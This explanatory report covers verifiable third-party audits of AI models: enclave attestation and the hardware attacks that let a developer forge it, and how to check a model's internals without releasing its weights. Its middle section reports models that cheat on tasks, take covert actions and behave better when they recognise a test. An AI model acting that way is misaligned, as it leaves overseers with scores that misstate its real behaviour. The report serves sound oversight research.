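In the second step, the audit itself, the developer and the auditor first check the enclave's attestation. The developer then uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads its encrypted questions and scoring program. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which stops either side's code from interfering with the rest of the system, and releases a single overall score. The score goes into a public log with an attestation that contains hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring program.

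The third step happens whenever someone uses the model. The developer serves it from another enclave, which fetches the audit record from the log and shuts down if the hash of the weights doesn't match the record. The user sends an encrypted prompt, and the enclave returns the answer with a new attestation that links the model, its audit score, the prompt and the answer.

Suppose the log has an entry for model 7f, which gave toxic answers to 2.4% of the prompts in test d3. A user's app receives an answer signed for model 7f, finds the entry and displays the score. If the developer tried to switch to a cheaper model with the hash a9, the enclave would not load it. The developer could run a9 outside the enclave but could not produce a valid signature for the answer.

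Apps can make this check without any effort from the user. Private AI services from Apple, WhatsApp and others work in a similar way, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), a study from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their apps check the enclave's attestation before sending any data.

A user can also keep a signed answer as evidence. If a model with a perfect safety score explained how to make a nerve agent, the developer could not deny that the answer came from the audited model.

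Publishing the score straight from the enclave makes it harder for a developer to hide a bad result. Whoever runs the machine could still cut its network connection, so the log should also record the start of every audit. Anyone could then see that a score was missing.

The log shows only the test's hash, so the public can check which test ran but not whether it was a good one. Schnabl and colleagues rely on a regulator to agree on the questions and scoring program with the auditor beforehand.

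### What the prototype cost to run

Schnabl and colleagues used AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, which gave them ordinary processors but no graphics card. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion weights, and stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory. They ran the model on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: multiple-choice questions (MMLU), news articles to summarise (XSum) and real messages to chatbots, some of which tried to get around safeguards (ToxicChat). As in OpenMined's 2024 rehearsal, neither the model nor the prompts were secret.

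| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave with four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Four cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Eight cores, no enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| Graphics card, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave was about 110 times slower than the graphics card and cost 48 times as much per token. Most of the slowdown came from running without a graphics card, since the enclave slowed the same four processor cores by only 10%. The enclave also required a larger machine, which doubled the hourly price. The paper's figure of 21.7 times the cost matches the four cores without an enclave.

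Even so, an audit with 200,000 tokens of answers would take about 30 hours and cost less than $12. Schnabl and colleagues expected an enclave with a graphics card to reduce the overhead to about five times. That estimate now looks pessimistic, given the overhead figures of around 5% for the H100.

Shrinking the model is a bigger problem than speed. The compact version answered 51.4% of the MMLU questions correctly, and the paper gives two figures for the full version, 54.6% and 58.9%. The share of toxic answers was 2.4% for the compact version and 2.6% for the full one, a difference of one answer in 500. The signed statement from the first step proves that the compact version came from the full one, but not that they behave alike, so a developer should serve the version that the auditor tested.

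The design also starts a fresh enclave for every user session, so nothing remains from earlier conversations. Copying the small model into the enclave took up to two minutes. At that speed, copying a model with a trillion one-byte weights could take eight hours. A frontier developer would have to keep its enclaves running and find another way to erase each conversation.

### Changes that an attestation can miss

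The product that customers use usually combines the model's weights with filters, tools such as web search, and a system prompt, which contains standing instructions for the model. The developer could change the filters, tools or system prompt after the audit.

| Difference between the audit and normal use | Does the user's attestation reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Different or retrained weights | Yes |
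| A new system prompt | Only if the attestation covers the prompt |
| A weaker filter inside the enclave | Only if the attestation covers the filter and its settings |
| A weaker filter on the developer's other servers | No |
| A new tool | Only if the attestation covers the list of tools, and never what an outside tool returns |
| The same model behaves better when it recognises a test | No |

Settings are easy to overlook. If a start-up option can turn off a filter but isn't part of the measured software, the developer can use it without changing the hash. Gloria Z reports that the security company Trail of Bits repeatedly found weaknesses of this kind when it reviewed WhatsApp's enclave system. Tinfoil's enclaves avoid the problem by measuring a configuration file and running a program at start-up that enforces it. An auditor could require the same for the system prompt, the filters and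 the list of tools.

Updates cause the opposite problem, because a minor correction changes a model's hash as completely as removing all its safety training would. The auditor and the developer therefore need to agree on which updates require a new audit. Otherwise the developer would have to repeat the audit after every small change, or users would learn to ignore the warnings.

This link between the tested model and the one in use would also benefit developers by helping them detect tampering by insiders, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers. The report describes the link as achievable with current methods and cites Anthropic's public commitment to build a prototype that signs a model's outputs so that others can trace them to particular weights.

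### Attacks on server memory

Schnabl and colleagues expected encrypted memory to keep out even an attacker with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, a few months after they published, researchers disproved this by revealing three attacks on Intel and AMD enclaves, each using a small device connected between the processor and its memory. The attacks did not target Amazon's Nitro, but the enclaves that protect NVIDIA graphics cards generally rely on Intel or AMD processors.

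Server enclaves have two weaknesses. The same data at the same place in memory always have the same encrypted form, so an observer can recognise repetitions. The processor also cannot check whether the data it reads are current. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares the memory to a locked notebook without dates or page numbers, where an old entry looks as valid as a new one. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers had better protection. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel gave up this protection to increase the encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

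SGX and TDX in the table are Intel's enclave technologies, and SEV-SNP is AMD's. DDR4 and DDR5 are the older and newer types of server memory.

| Attack | Affected products | What the researchers gained |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap (October 2025) | SGX with DDR4 | Secret keys |
| Battering RAM (October 2025) | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Intel's attestation keys, and other secret keys on AMD machines |
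| DDRop (September 2026) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | On TDX, protected data and forged attestations |

The equipment for these attacks was cheap. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, says the device used in that attack cost less than 50 euros. The parts for DDRop cost $159, not counting research and assembly. Installing the DDRop hardware takes one brief visit to the machine, after which the attacker needs only software. When TEE.fail appeared, The Hacker News (2025) reported that it had no known use outside research.

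TEE.fail also undermined NVIDIA's protection without compromising the graphics card itself. With a stolen Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could pass off an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own. They then ran AI programs with no protection and still passed the checks. The Gemini evaluation used the same combination of an Intel processor and an NVIDIA card.

Three other attacks in 2026 needed only control of the server's software, not physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting the root secret behind the attestation keys of an older generation of AMD server chips. *Mior* (2026) presents an attack on SEV-SNP that can read and change protected memory or forge attestations. The attack in *SKYFALL* leaks data from protected virtual machines on AMD processors.

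### How the manufacturers replied

Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves were never meant to resist physical attacks. AMD plans no countermeasures to TEE.fail, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not fix the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. NVIDIA learned of the attack in June 2025 and was preparing a statement that October, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

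After the Battering RAM attack, Intel (2025) recommended an optional, stricter memory mode on its newer processors. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this mode would stop DDRop from tampering with other customers' virtual machines. They also found that attackers could still forge the attestation of a machine they had started themselves, which is what a dishonest developer would need to do.

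Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel is moving its customers to TDX. The move alone does not solve the problem of hardware attacks, because TEE.fail and DDRop both work on TDX.

### The machine's operator may want to cheat

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for ordinary cloud computing. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's technology, explains that customers do not have to trust the cloud company's software but must trust the company not to attack the hardware. A large cloud company would risk its whole business by attacking its hardware to spy on one customer.

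In an audit, the developer, which wants a good score, may have access to the hardware. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system. That is a serious obstacle for an intruder but not for a developer that runs its own data centre.

Chuang and colleagues showed that a key from one Intel server can sign false reports for another computer, so a developer would not even have to tamper with the machine chosen for the audit. A developer with such a key could set up a fake enclave, read the evaluator's prompts and invent the score. It could also falsely assure users that they were getting the audited model. The public log would make matters worse by displaying the false record as genuine.

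If the evaluator ran the machine instead, the weights would be at risk, because a stolen model could be worth far more than the equipment needed to steal it.

The evaluator can correct a false score by repeating the test, but once the developer has read the secret prompts, the evaluator has to replace them. Countermeasures that only check the score are therefore not a substitute for those that prevent an attack.

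### Neutral hosts

A neutral host, such as a university or a cloud company with no interest in the result, would have access to the hardware but no motive to cheat. If it used an enclave, it could see the weights and the prompts only by attacking its own hardware.

Users would still need to know they had reached the neutral host's machine, because an ordinary attestation does not show who runs a server. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which an attacker could redirect a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of linking the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

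Every processor has a unique identification number, and *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that hosts issue a signed certificate for each of their processors. Suppose a university has certified processor 5512, and a developer uses a stolen key from processor 8093 to forge a report. The manufacturer's certificate links that key to 8093, so the user's app would find that the university had not certified that processor and reject the report.

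The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. A host can also withdraw a certificate when it sells a server or discovers an attack, without waiting for the manufacturer. Intel offers a similar system for its own chips, and AMD offers one for cloud companies. Sakurai's design works with both companies' chips and is open to any organisation.

This is the most useful available countermeasure, and it requires no new hardware, but it only shifts the need for trust to the host. Sakurai assumes that attackers cannot enter the host's premises and that nobody tampered with the machines before delivery. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention both dangers, as well as governments forcing a host to give them access.

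The developer must also agree to send its weights to the host, which is more realistic for a short test than for everyday service. A neutral host could protect the audit, but afterwards users would often still depend on the developer's own machines.

### Guards, seals and inspections

Physically guarding a server is practical for a single audit. The two sides could choose one at random from a supplier's stock, inspect it together and keep staff beside it until the test ends. Inspection alone would not be enough, because someone can install the DDRop device in minutes. Random selection would make it harder to prepare a compromised machine, but would not help if the manufacturer had compromised every machine.

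Guards cannot stop an attack that uses only software, so a developer that manages the server remotely could still try one like Mior. The two sides should therefore require the latest security updates and let a neutral administrator run the machine.

Guarding thousands of servers for months would be much harder. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors it. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. All parties could inspect the design because it would be open source.

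The proposal expresses confidence that some version of this is technically feasible, but warns that early versions may be less secure. Most company audits don't need anything this ambitious. A simpler enclosure that only recorded tampering could still deter a developer that expected an inspection.

### Checking the score without trusting one machine

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that people can choose which attestation to trust. This protects the score but puts the prompts at greater risk. If each of three enclaves independently has a 10% chance of being insecure, the chance that all three are insecure is 0.1%, but the chance that at least one leaks the prompts is 27%.

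The enclaves also share weaknesses, since TEE.fail and DDRop affected both Intel and AMD. An evaluator could reduce the risk by running all its prompts on the enclave it trusts most and repeating only a few of them elsewhere.

A repeated run can also reveal whether someone altered the answers. If the evaluator reruns 50 randomly chosen prompts out of 1,000 on a trusted machine, and someone changed 50 of the original answers, the sample has a 93% chance of including at least one of them. But if someone changed only the ten most dangerous answers, the sample would miss them all about 60% of the time. For a biological weapons audit, the evaluator should therefore deliberately include some of the prompts that matter most.

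This check requires the individual answers. AVERI received them in the Gemini evaluation, but Attestable Audits releases only the overall score. Rounding differences between runs could also look like cheating. The AViD report mentions a recent prototype, presented by Roy Rinberg of Harvard University, that overcomes this problem.

Zero-knowledge proofs offer a check that does not depend on the chip makers. After the test, the evaluator could reveal 50 random prompts, and the developer would prove how its committed model answers them. At FlashProve's reported speed, this would take about eight minutes on one H100. The evaluator would lose 5% of its prompts, which is reasonable in exchange for evidence that the enclave reported the other answers accurately. However, the evaluator would need to account for the same rounding differences when comparing the answers.

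Neither repeated runs nor proofs can show that the prompts stayed secret. A developer could copy every prompt from a compromised enclave, still report the true score, and then train its next model on those prompts.

### How far researchers trust enclaves

Gloria Z considers the chip makers' control of the attestation keys the hardest problem. Anyone who can certify keys for Intel, AMD or NVIDIA could produce a valid report without having a chip. Rival governments are unlikely to accept a treaty that depends entirely on companies based in one of their countries.

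An enclave also cannot show what other machines are doing. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 graphics cards, each performing 10^15 operations per second. If its operator secretly used 1% of the cards for training, it would take about 100 days to reach 10^24 operations, a strict limit in a treaty that MIRI has proposed. During that time, every attestation from the other 99% could be genuine.

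Gloria Z is still optimistic and describes the security problems as "numerous and fixable". Companies already sell private AI services that depend on enclaves, which gives them a financial reason to improve the technology. Openly designed security chips have also reached some commercial products, so outsiders may eventually be able to inspect more of the hardware. But, as Gloria Z acknowledges, ordinary customers give companies little reason to defend against a hostile government.

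The AViD report reaches a similar conclusion about governments. It recommends adding outside measurements, such as power use, where a state controls the data centre, because the state could manipulate reports from inside. These measurements are less precise but reveal fewer commercial secrets.

The most pessimistic arguments concern treaties between rival states, and auditing a company is easier. The evaluator and the developer can agree on a neutral host, guard one machine for a few hours and check part of the score with proofs. A developer caught forging an attestation could also face legal action and lose its customers' trust. Under these conditions, enclaves are good enough for many company audits, despite the attacks. Enclaves provide weaker evidence about the model that customers use later, because the developer usually controls the machines running it and has much more time to tamper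 with them. Proofs of a random sample of the developer's answers are a better long-term check on that model.

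## Proposals for auditing a model's internals without releasing them

An enclave can hide an evaluator's prompts from the developer, but the model still has to process them. If the model detects a test, it may behave better than it does with ordinary users. The enclave would then report the score correctly, but the score would mislead the public about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

### Models that recognise tests

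In a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was under evaluation, according to a Chinese news report on the institute's findings (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a wider decline in several properties that help monitors catch misbehaving models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected.

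A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting differently, and the evidence on whether suspicion changes behaviour is mixed. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3. When the researchers deleted the passages in which o3 reasoned that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

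*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blog post by peralice (2026), describes a quick experiment in which a newer model reacted more strongly. Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with an obvious way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When a line was added saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, it cheated in only 7%. The same line barely changed the cheating rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, as peralice says, and covers a single task.

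The OpenAI paper *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially, and a false description had the opposite effect to a true one.

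These findings are consistent with each other if what the model infers about a test's purpose matters more than being tested. The line peralice added identified the test as a benchmark and also gave its purpose, which was to measure behaviour. In an audit for biological weapons risk, the purpose is hard to disguise because the prompts are requests for exactly the kind of help a model should refuse.

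Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model about a test may change nothing, so Apollo Research goes too far in wanting evaluators to assume that test recognition always affects their results. But Hsu and Arnesen's models also did worse in tests than in real use, so an evaluator with only a score cannot tell whether it is too high or too low.

### Reading and changing activations

Some developers let evaluators read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but this reveals only part of what the model has noticed. Apollo Research cites an analysis of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic found signs of unspoken test recognition in 6.5% of cases. The model put this recognition into words in only 0.8% of cases.

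Signs that a model has recognised a test without saying so are in its activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates on the way to each token. Suppose a model had only two activations, which average (1, 4) on ordinary requests and (5, 4) on obvious tests. The first number then seems to track whether the model has recognised a test. If a secret prompt produces (4.8, 2), the model has probably recognised it as a test. Researchers call this kind of check a probe. In a real model, the signal is spread over thousands of numbers.

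For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with tools of this kind review each audit transcript. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of the transcripts contained internal signs of test recognition that a judging model linked to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this recognition changed the model's behaviour.

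An evaluator could estimate the effect by steering the model, which means changing its activations while it runs. In the example, the evaluator would reset the first number to 1 and let the model continue as if the request were real. If a model gives 20 dangerous answers to 1,000 secret prompts normally and 60 when steered this way, the normal score of 2% probably understates the risk. The evaluator should also steer the model in an unrelated direction to check whether any interference makes it misbehave.

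Anthropic suppressed signals of test recognition in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and Apollo Research reports that certain kinds of misaligned behaviour became somewhat more common. An outside evaluator who repeated this would need only the three totals, not the models' activations.

### Which questions need which access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access. At AL1, evaluators get black-box access and minimal information about the model, which might be enough for a minor update. AL2 adds a limited view of the internals and substantial information, and suits a model significantly more capable than the last. AL3 gives full access to the internals, permission to fine-tune the model and comprehensive information. Charnock and colleagues suggest it for step changes in capability,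 or when the decision to release a model depends on the audit.

Applied to typical audit questions, the levels work out roughly as follows:

| Audit question | What the evaluator needs | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model answer dangerous requests? | Its answers, ideally also from a version without safeguards | AL1 |
| How close did it come to a dangerous answer that it did not give? | The probabilities of each next token | AL2 |
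| Does it recognise the test? | Activations | AL2 for a limited view |
| Does it behave worse when it thinks a situation is real? | Steering | AL3 |
| Did safety training remove a dangerous ability or only hide it? | Fine-tuning | AL3 |
| Did it learn from dangerous documents? | Searches of the training data | Depends on the information shared, not on access to the model |

Fine-tuning can expose a hidden ability. If a model refuses every question about a pathogen, an evaluator can train it briefly on a few harmless biology questions with full answers so that it stops refusing. If the model then answers expert questions on subjects the extra training did not cover, it must have had the knowledge before that training.

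Other questions concern how the model came to behave as it does. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that testing the finished model will not be enough to tell whether it is scheming. Assessors would also examine earlier versions, the tasks and rewards used in training, and the developer's response to warning signs.

Deeper access is of little use if auditors don't have time to use it. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. That may be long enough to run a prepared set of prompts, but it is hardly long enough to build a reliable probe for an unfamiliar model.

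### An enclave with a standard interface

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a way to study a model's internals without receiving its weights. It is meant to find problems that black-box tests cannot reliably detect, such as suppressed abilities and dangerous knowledge that a developer tried and failed to remove.

The model runs in an enclave. A standard Evaluation Instrumentation Interface gives the evaluator signals from inside the model but not its weights. A controlled release stage then restricts what may leave the enclave, to limit how much of the model anyone could extract.

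A test for recognition could work like this:

1. The developer sends its weights to the enclave, and the evaluator sends its prompts and probe.
2. The evaluator asks the interface to run the prompts and apply the probe halfway through the model.
3. The interface calculates a result for each prompt inside the enclave.
4. The release stage checks that the output has the agreed form, such as a single percentage, and sends it to the evaluator.

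A common interface would let an evaluator use the same request for models from different developers. It could also hide some of the architecture. For example, an evaluator could specify a point "halfway through" a model without learning how many layers it has.

The paper proposes three hosting arrangements that divide trust differently, so that as many developers as possible will take part. A neutral host would again be the safest choice, because a developer that broke into its own enclave could read the evaluator's probe and train its next model to avoid triggering it.

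The paper rates the enclave technology as ready for production, but the interface is a concrete design that still has to be built and tested. The paper recommends starting with a pilot facility for a limited set of safety claims.

Calling this design "ready" is fair for a model that fits on one graphics card, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did, but optimistic for the largest models. Trask and colleagues list enclaves that span many machines as future work, and the attacks on server memory affect this design too. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance, the highest of which could let auditors rule out serious deception by the developer. They consider the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

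The interface may also be the hardest part to trust. In the Gemini evaluation, AVERI accepted some proprietary code that it could not inspect, and an interface that reads activations has to connect closely to that kind of code. An evaluator can often see that an answer is wrong, but nobody knows in advance what a correct activation looks like, so altered ones would be hard to spot. As a safeguard, the evaluator could run an openly available model through the same interface and compare the activations with ones it calculated itself. This would catch faults in the interface, but not code that behaved differently with the secret model.

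*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure audit infrastructure that is possible and what is in place. A small demonstration exists, at least for training data.

### Searching training data from outside

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and OpenMined tested whether an outsider could search a language model's private training data without receiving the data. EleutherAI acted as the developer and hosted more than 200,000 documents. Most came from public collections of web pages and chatbot exchanges. The rest came from a non-public set that AISI supplied, which included many documents about certain biological agents.

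The evaluator used PySyft, the software that later managed the Gemini evaluation. As in the 2024 rehearsal, the evaluator tried its program on mock data before submitting it for review. EleutherAI approved the program, ran it on the real documents and inspected the results before releasing a summary. The evaluator never received the documents.

The search targeted three fairly harmless agents as stand-ins for dangerous ones: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, influenza, and the common respiratory virus RSV. It used a standard method that ranks a document highly if it often contains a word that is rare in the rest of the collection.

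| Search term | Documents returned | Share of returned documents that were relevant | Share of relevant documents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 0.01% | 79% | 79% |
| RSV | 0.03% | 11% | 60% |
| influenza | 0.03% | 21% | 57% |

In a collection of 200,000, 0.03% is about 60 documents. The influenza search therefore returned about 13 relevant documents and 47 irrelevant ones, and missed about 10 others. (EleutherAI also puts the total flagged at roughly 60, whereas the three percentages add up to about 140, so the searches may have overlapped.)

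That was enough to show that the material was present, which was all the evaluator wanted to know. The same search would give much weaker evidence that material was absent, because many of the documents it missed described products and laboratory supplies. It might find nothing in a collection that contained only documents of that kind.

EleutherAI could calculate these percentages because it knew which documents were relevant. In a real audit, nobody would know this, so EleutherAI advises evaluators to measure how well a search works before they run it remotely. An evaluator could also ask a neutral party to plant test documents in the collection and count how many the search finds.

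The demonstration did not prove that the program ran as agreed or used the data the developer had promised. A dishonest developer could have removed the worst documents first. EleutherAI leaves this problem to future work. An enclave could show which program ran, and a commitment made before training, as in ZKAudit, could show that the developer had not swapped the data since.

### How much could leak through the results

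Audit results reveal something about a model's weights even if the weights never leave the enclave. One safeguard is to limit how much data leaves. A trillion one-byte weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, whereas an activation vector of 16,000 two-byte values takes up 32 kilobytes.

| What leaves the enclave | Size | Compared with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 percentages, each from a test with 500 prompts | About 1 kilobyte | A billionth |
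| 100,000 answers of 1,000 characters | 0.1 gigabytes | 0.01% |
| One million activation vectors | 32 gigabytes | 3.2% |
| Activations from all of 100 layers, for 1,000 prompts and answers totalling 450,000 tokens | 1,440 gigabytes | 144% |

A limit of 32 gigabytes would prevent an evaluator from taking a full copy of the weights in one audit. But if hidden code sent out weights instead of activations, 32 audits would be enough to copy the whole model. The limit therefore has to apply to the total output from all audits of a model, including those by other evaluators who might collude.

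Size is a poor measure of harm, however, because some of the most valuable information is small. A prompt that gets past a model's safety filter may be a single sentence. A rival can also train its own model to imitate another model's answers. The 100,000 answers in the table take up only 0.01% as much space as the weights, yet they could teach a smaller model a good deal about a narrow subject. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) therefore treats "capability reconstruction" as a separate risk from model theft.

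Activations can also reveal weights directly. Suppose that part of a layer multiplies two inputs by two secret weights and adds the results. Inputs of 2 and 1 give 7, and inputs of 1 and 3 give 11:

2w₁ + w₂ = 7 and w₁ + 3w₂ = 11.

A layer that turns 16,000 numbers into 16,000 others has 256 million weights. In principle, 16,000 suitable pairs of input and output vectors would reveal nearly all of them, apart from rounding errors. Those pairs take up about one gigabyte, so a 32-gigabyte limit would leave room for the pairs from about 30 such layers.

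### What the safeguards cost an auditor

Releasing only totals and averages reveals the least about the model. A percentage from 500 prompts has 501 possible values, so even a thousand such percentages could reveal very little of it. But the evaluator must know beforehand what to ask. If a probe indicates that the model recognised 6% of the prompts as tests, the evaluator cannot look at those prompts' activations to find out why, or whether the probe was wrong.

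As with the incident counts, subtracting one total from another can still reveal an individual result. That may be harmless if the result is only whether one prompt set off the probe, but with private training documents it could show whether a particular person's file was in the collection.

Limiting the number of queries makes such comparisons harder but makes the results less precise. If the true rate of test recognition is 6%, an estimate from 1,000 prompts will usually fall within about 1.5 percentage points of it, and an estimate from 100 prompts within about 5. Charnock and colleagues warn that usage limits can prevent evaluators from getting statistically significant results. Evaluators also need spare queries to fix mistakes and follow up on surprising results. A fair rule would therefore limit the results that leave the enclave but let the evaluator run as many prompts inside it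 as the hardware allows.

Differential privacy works reasonably well for searches of training data, where each document is one record among many. With ε = 0.1, the standard method adds noise that shifts the count by about 10 on average, up or down. The subtilis search returned about 20 documents, so the evaluator might see 9 or 32. A search of a collection with no such documents might show 8, so the evaluator couldn't reliably tell whether a collection contained any. With ε = 1, the average shift is only 1, but each document has less protection. Repeated searches also weaken the protection, since ten searches at ε = 0.1 together count as ε = 1.

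Differential privacy does not work for keeping a model's weights secret during an audit. If the whole model is the record that needs protection, differential privacy requires the result to be nearly the same whichever model is in the enclave. The audit would then be useless, because a safe model and a dangerous one would get almost the same score.

Human review is the most flexible safeguard. EleutherAI's staff could read about 60 flagged documents and decide what to release, and they suggest that a developer might share a few examples when a summary is hard to interpret. But activation vectors are harder for a person to review, because they are just lists of numbers, and spending one second on each of a million would take 278 hours. A reviewer from the developer could also withhold unwelcome results before the auditor saw them. A neutral reviewer would be better, as long as both sides trust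 that person with their secrets.

Most questions about internals are best answered by calculating the result inside the enclave and releasing a fixed number of totals. This works for tests planned in advance, such as the steering comparison, but not for open-ended investigation, in which an evaluator searches a model for problems nobody has anticipated.

Sending auditors to the developer is one alternative for that kind of work. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit evaluator Transluce, describes a six-week arrangement, agreed in November 2026, under which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and review the company's internal alignment tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material only to part of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, and using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share. But a summary could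 leave out a detail the auditor needed, and the auditor could not easily tell.

### Developers' objections and evaluators' replies

Developers object mainly on security grounds. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator who can fine-tune a model and inspect its safety filters learns how to get around those filters, and that a malicious evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. They reply that developers can provide access through interfaces without releasing the weights, and that other industries already manage similar risks with temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and staff screening.

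Ordinary security precautions matter as much as the cryptography. Hurel and colleagues, whose Google-supported project drew on 39 experts, list seven risks of outside access, including stolen login details, accidental exposure and access that continues after an audit has ended. A limit on outputs offers little protection if a thief can log in as the evaluator and the limit resets every week.

Evaluators who work for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Technology cannot prevent this, because the knowledge is in their heads. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, but these do not cover an auditor who examines two rivals in the same month. Showing evaluators only totals reduces the risk, because they see less of the internals and so have less to pass on.

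Staff time is a more practical objection, because the people who could prepare secure access are often busy with the release. Charnock and colleagues recommend standard terms and a single contact person for each audit. A standard interface would also save time, but only after the developer had connected its first model.

A developer might also argue that it can deal with models recognising tests without outside auditors. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring models in training and in use, alongside fixed tests and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring real use avoids some of the problems of artificial tests, but the public has to trust the developer's account of the results.

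Apollo Research proposes that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators don't need it. Apollo Research tests models for developers and would benefit from such a rule, but the rule is reasonable. If a developer has steered its model to check a safety score before release, the tool already exists, and an outside evaluator could repeat the check inside an enclave and take away only the totals.

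## European law on access to health records and to AI models

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same access as a developer's own staff, but nothing obliges a developer to agree. Enclaves and proofs can make access safer, but they cannot force a developer to grant it, decide who qualifies for it or set a deadline. European law will do all three for health records. For AI models, it gives the European Commission strong powers but gives independent evaluators much less power.

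### A permit to use health records

The European Health Data Space regulation of February 2025 covers the use of health records for treating patients and their reuse for other purposes. It requires hospitals and most other holders of health data to supply records when a public authority approves a request. Each member state must appoint at least one such authority, called a health data access body.

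Any person or organisation may apply for access to health records, but only for certain purposes, including scientific research to benefit patients, which can involve testing AI systems. The regulation bans other uses, such as advertising or setting insurance premiums, and patients can opt out of having their records reused.

Suppose a company wants to test a lung cancer detector on 20,000 chest X-rays from several hospitals in one country:

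1. The company applies to the access body. It names everyone who will see the data and describes the purpose, the safeguards and the computing power it needs. It must also justify any request for pseudonymised records, in which a code replaces each patient's identity, because the default is anonymised data.
2. The access body has three months to decide on a complete application and can extend this by another three. If it refuses, it must give reasons.
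3. If it approves, it immediately requests the X-rays from the hospitals. Once they arrive, it normally has two months to make them available.
4. The company runs its detector in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system that it can use but cannot freely copy data from.
5. The company asks to download its results. The access body reviews the request and releases only non-personal data, such as the percentage of cancers that the detector found.
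6. The company reports its results to the access body and helps to publish them on that body's website. The X-rays must be gone from the environment within six months of the permit's expiry.

The access body's steps could take five months, or eight with the extension, plus the time the hospitals need to deliver the images. An applicant that needs only a statistic can instead send a question and receive an anonymised answer without entering the environment. This resembles an audit of a model's internals that releases only totals.

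Exporting a model trained on the X-rays would be harder to judge than exporting a score. Article 73, which governs these environments, does not mention trained models, and Sheller and colleagues warned that a model's weights can reveal training data.

### Rules for the secure environment

Only people named in the permit may enter the environment, each with a personal login. They can see only the data that the permit covers. The access body must keep access logs for at least a year and arrange regular audits, including audits by outsiders. A company that extracts personal data faces a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

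These rules protect the records from the user but not from the host. The access body collects and prepares the records, so it is the kind of trusted third party that Bluemke and colleagues thought would need oversight. The regulation provides some oversight through outside audits, a right to complain and rules against conflicts of interest. An enclave would reduce the need to trust the host.

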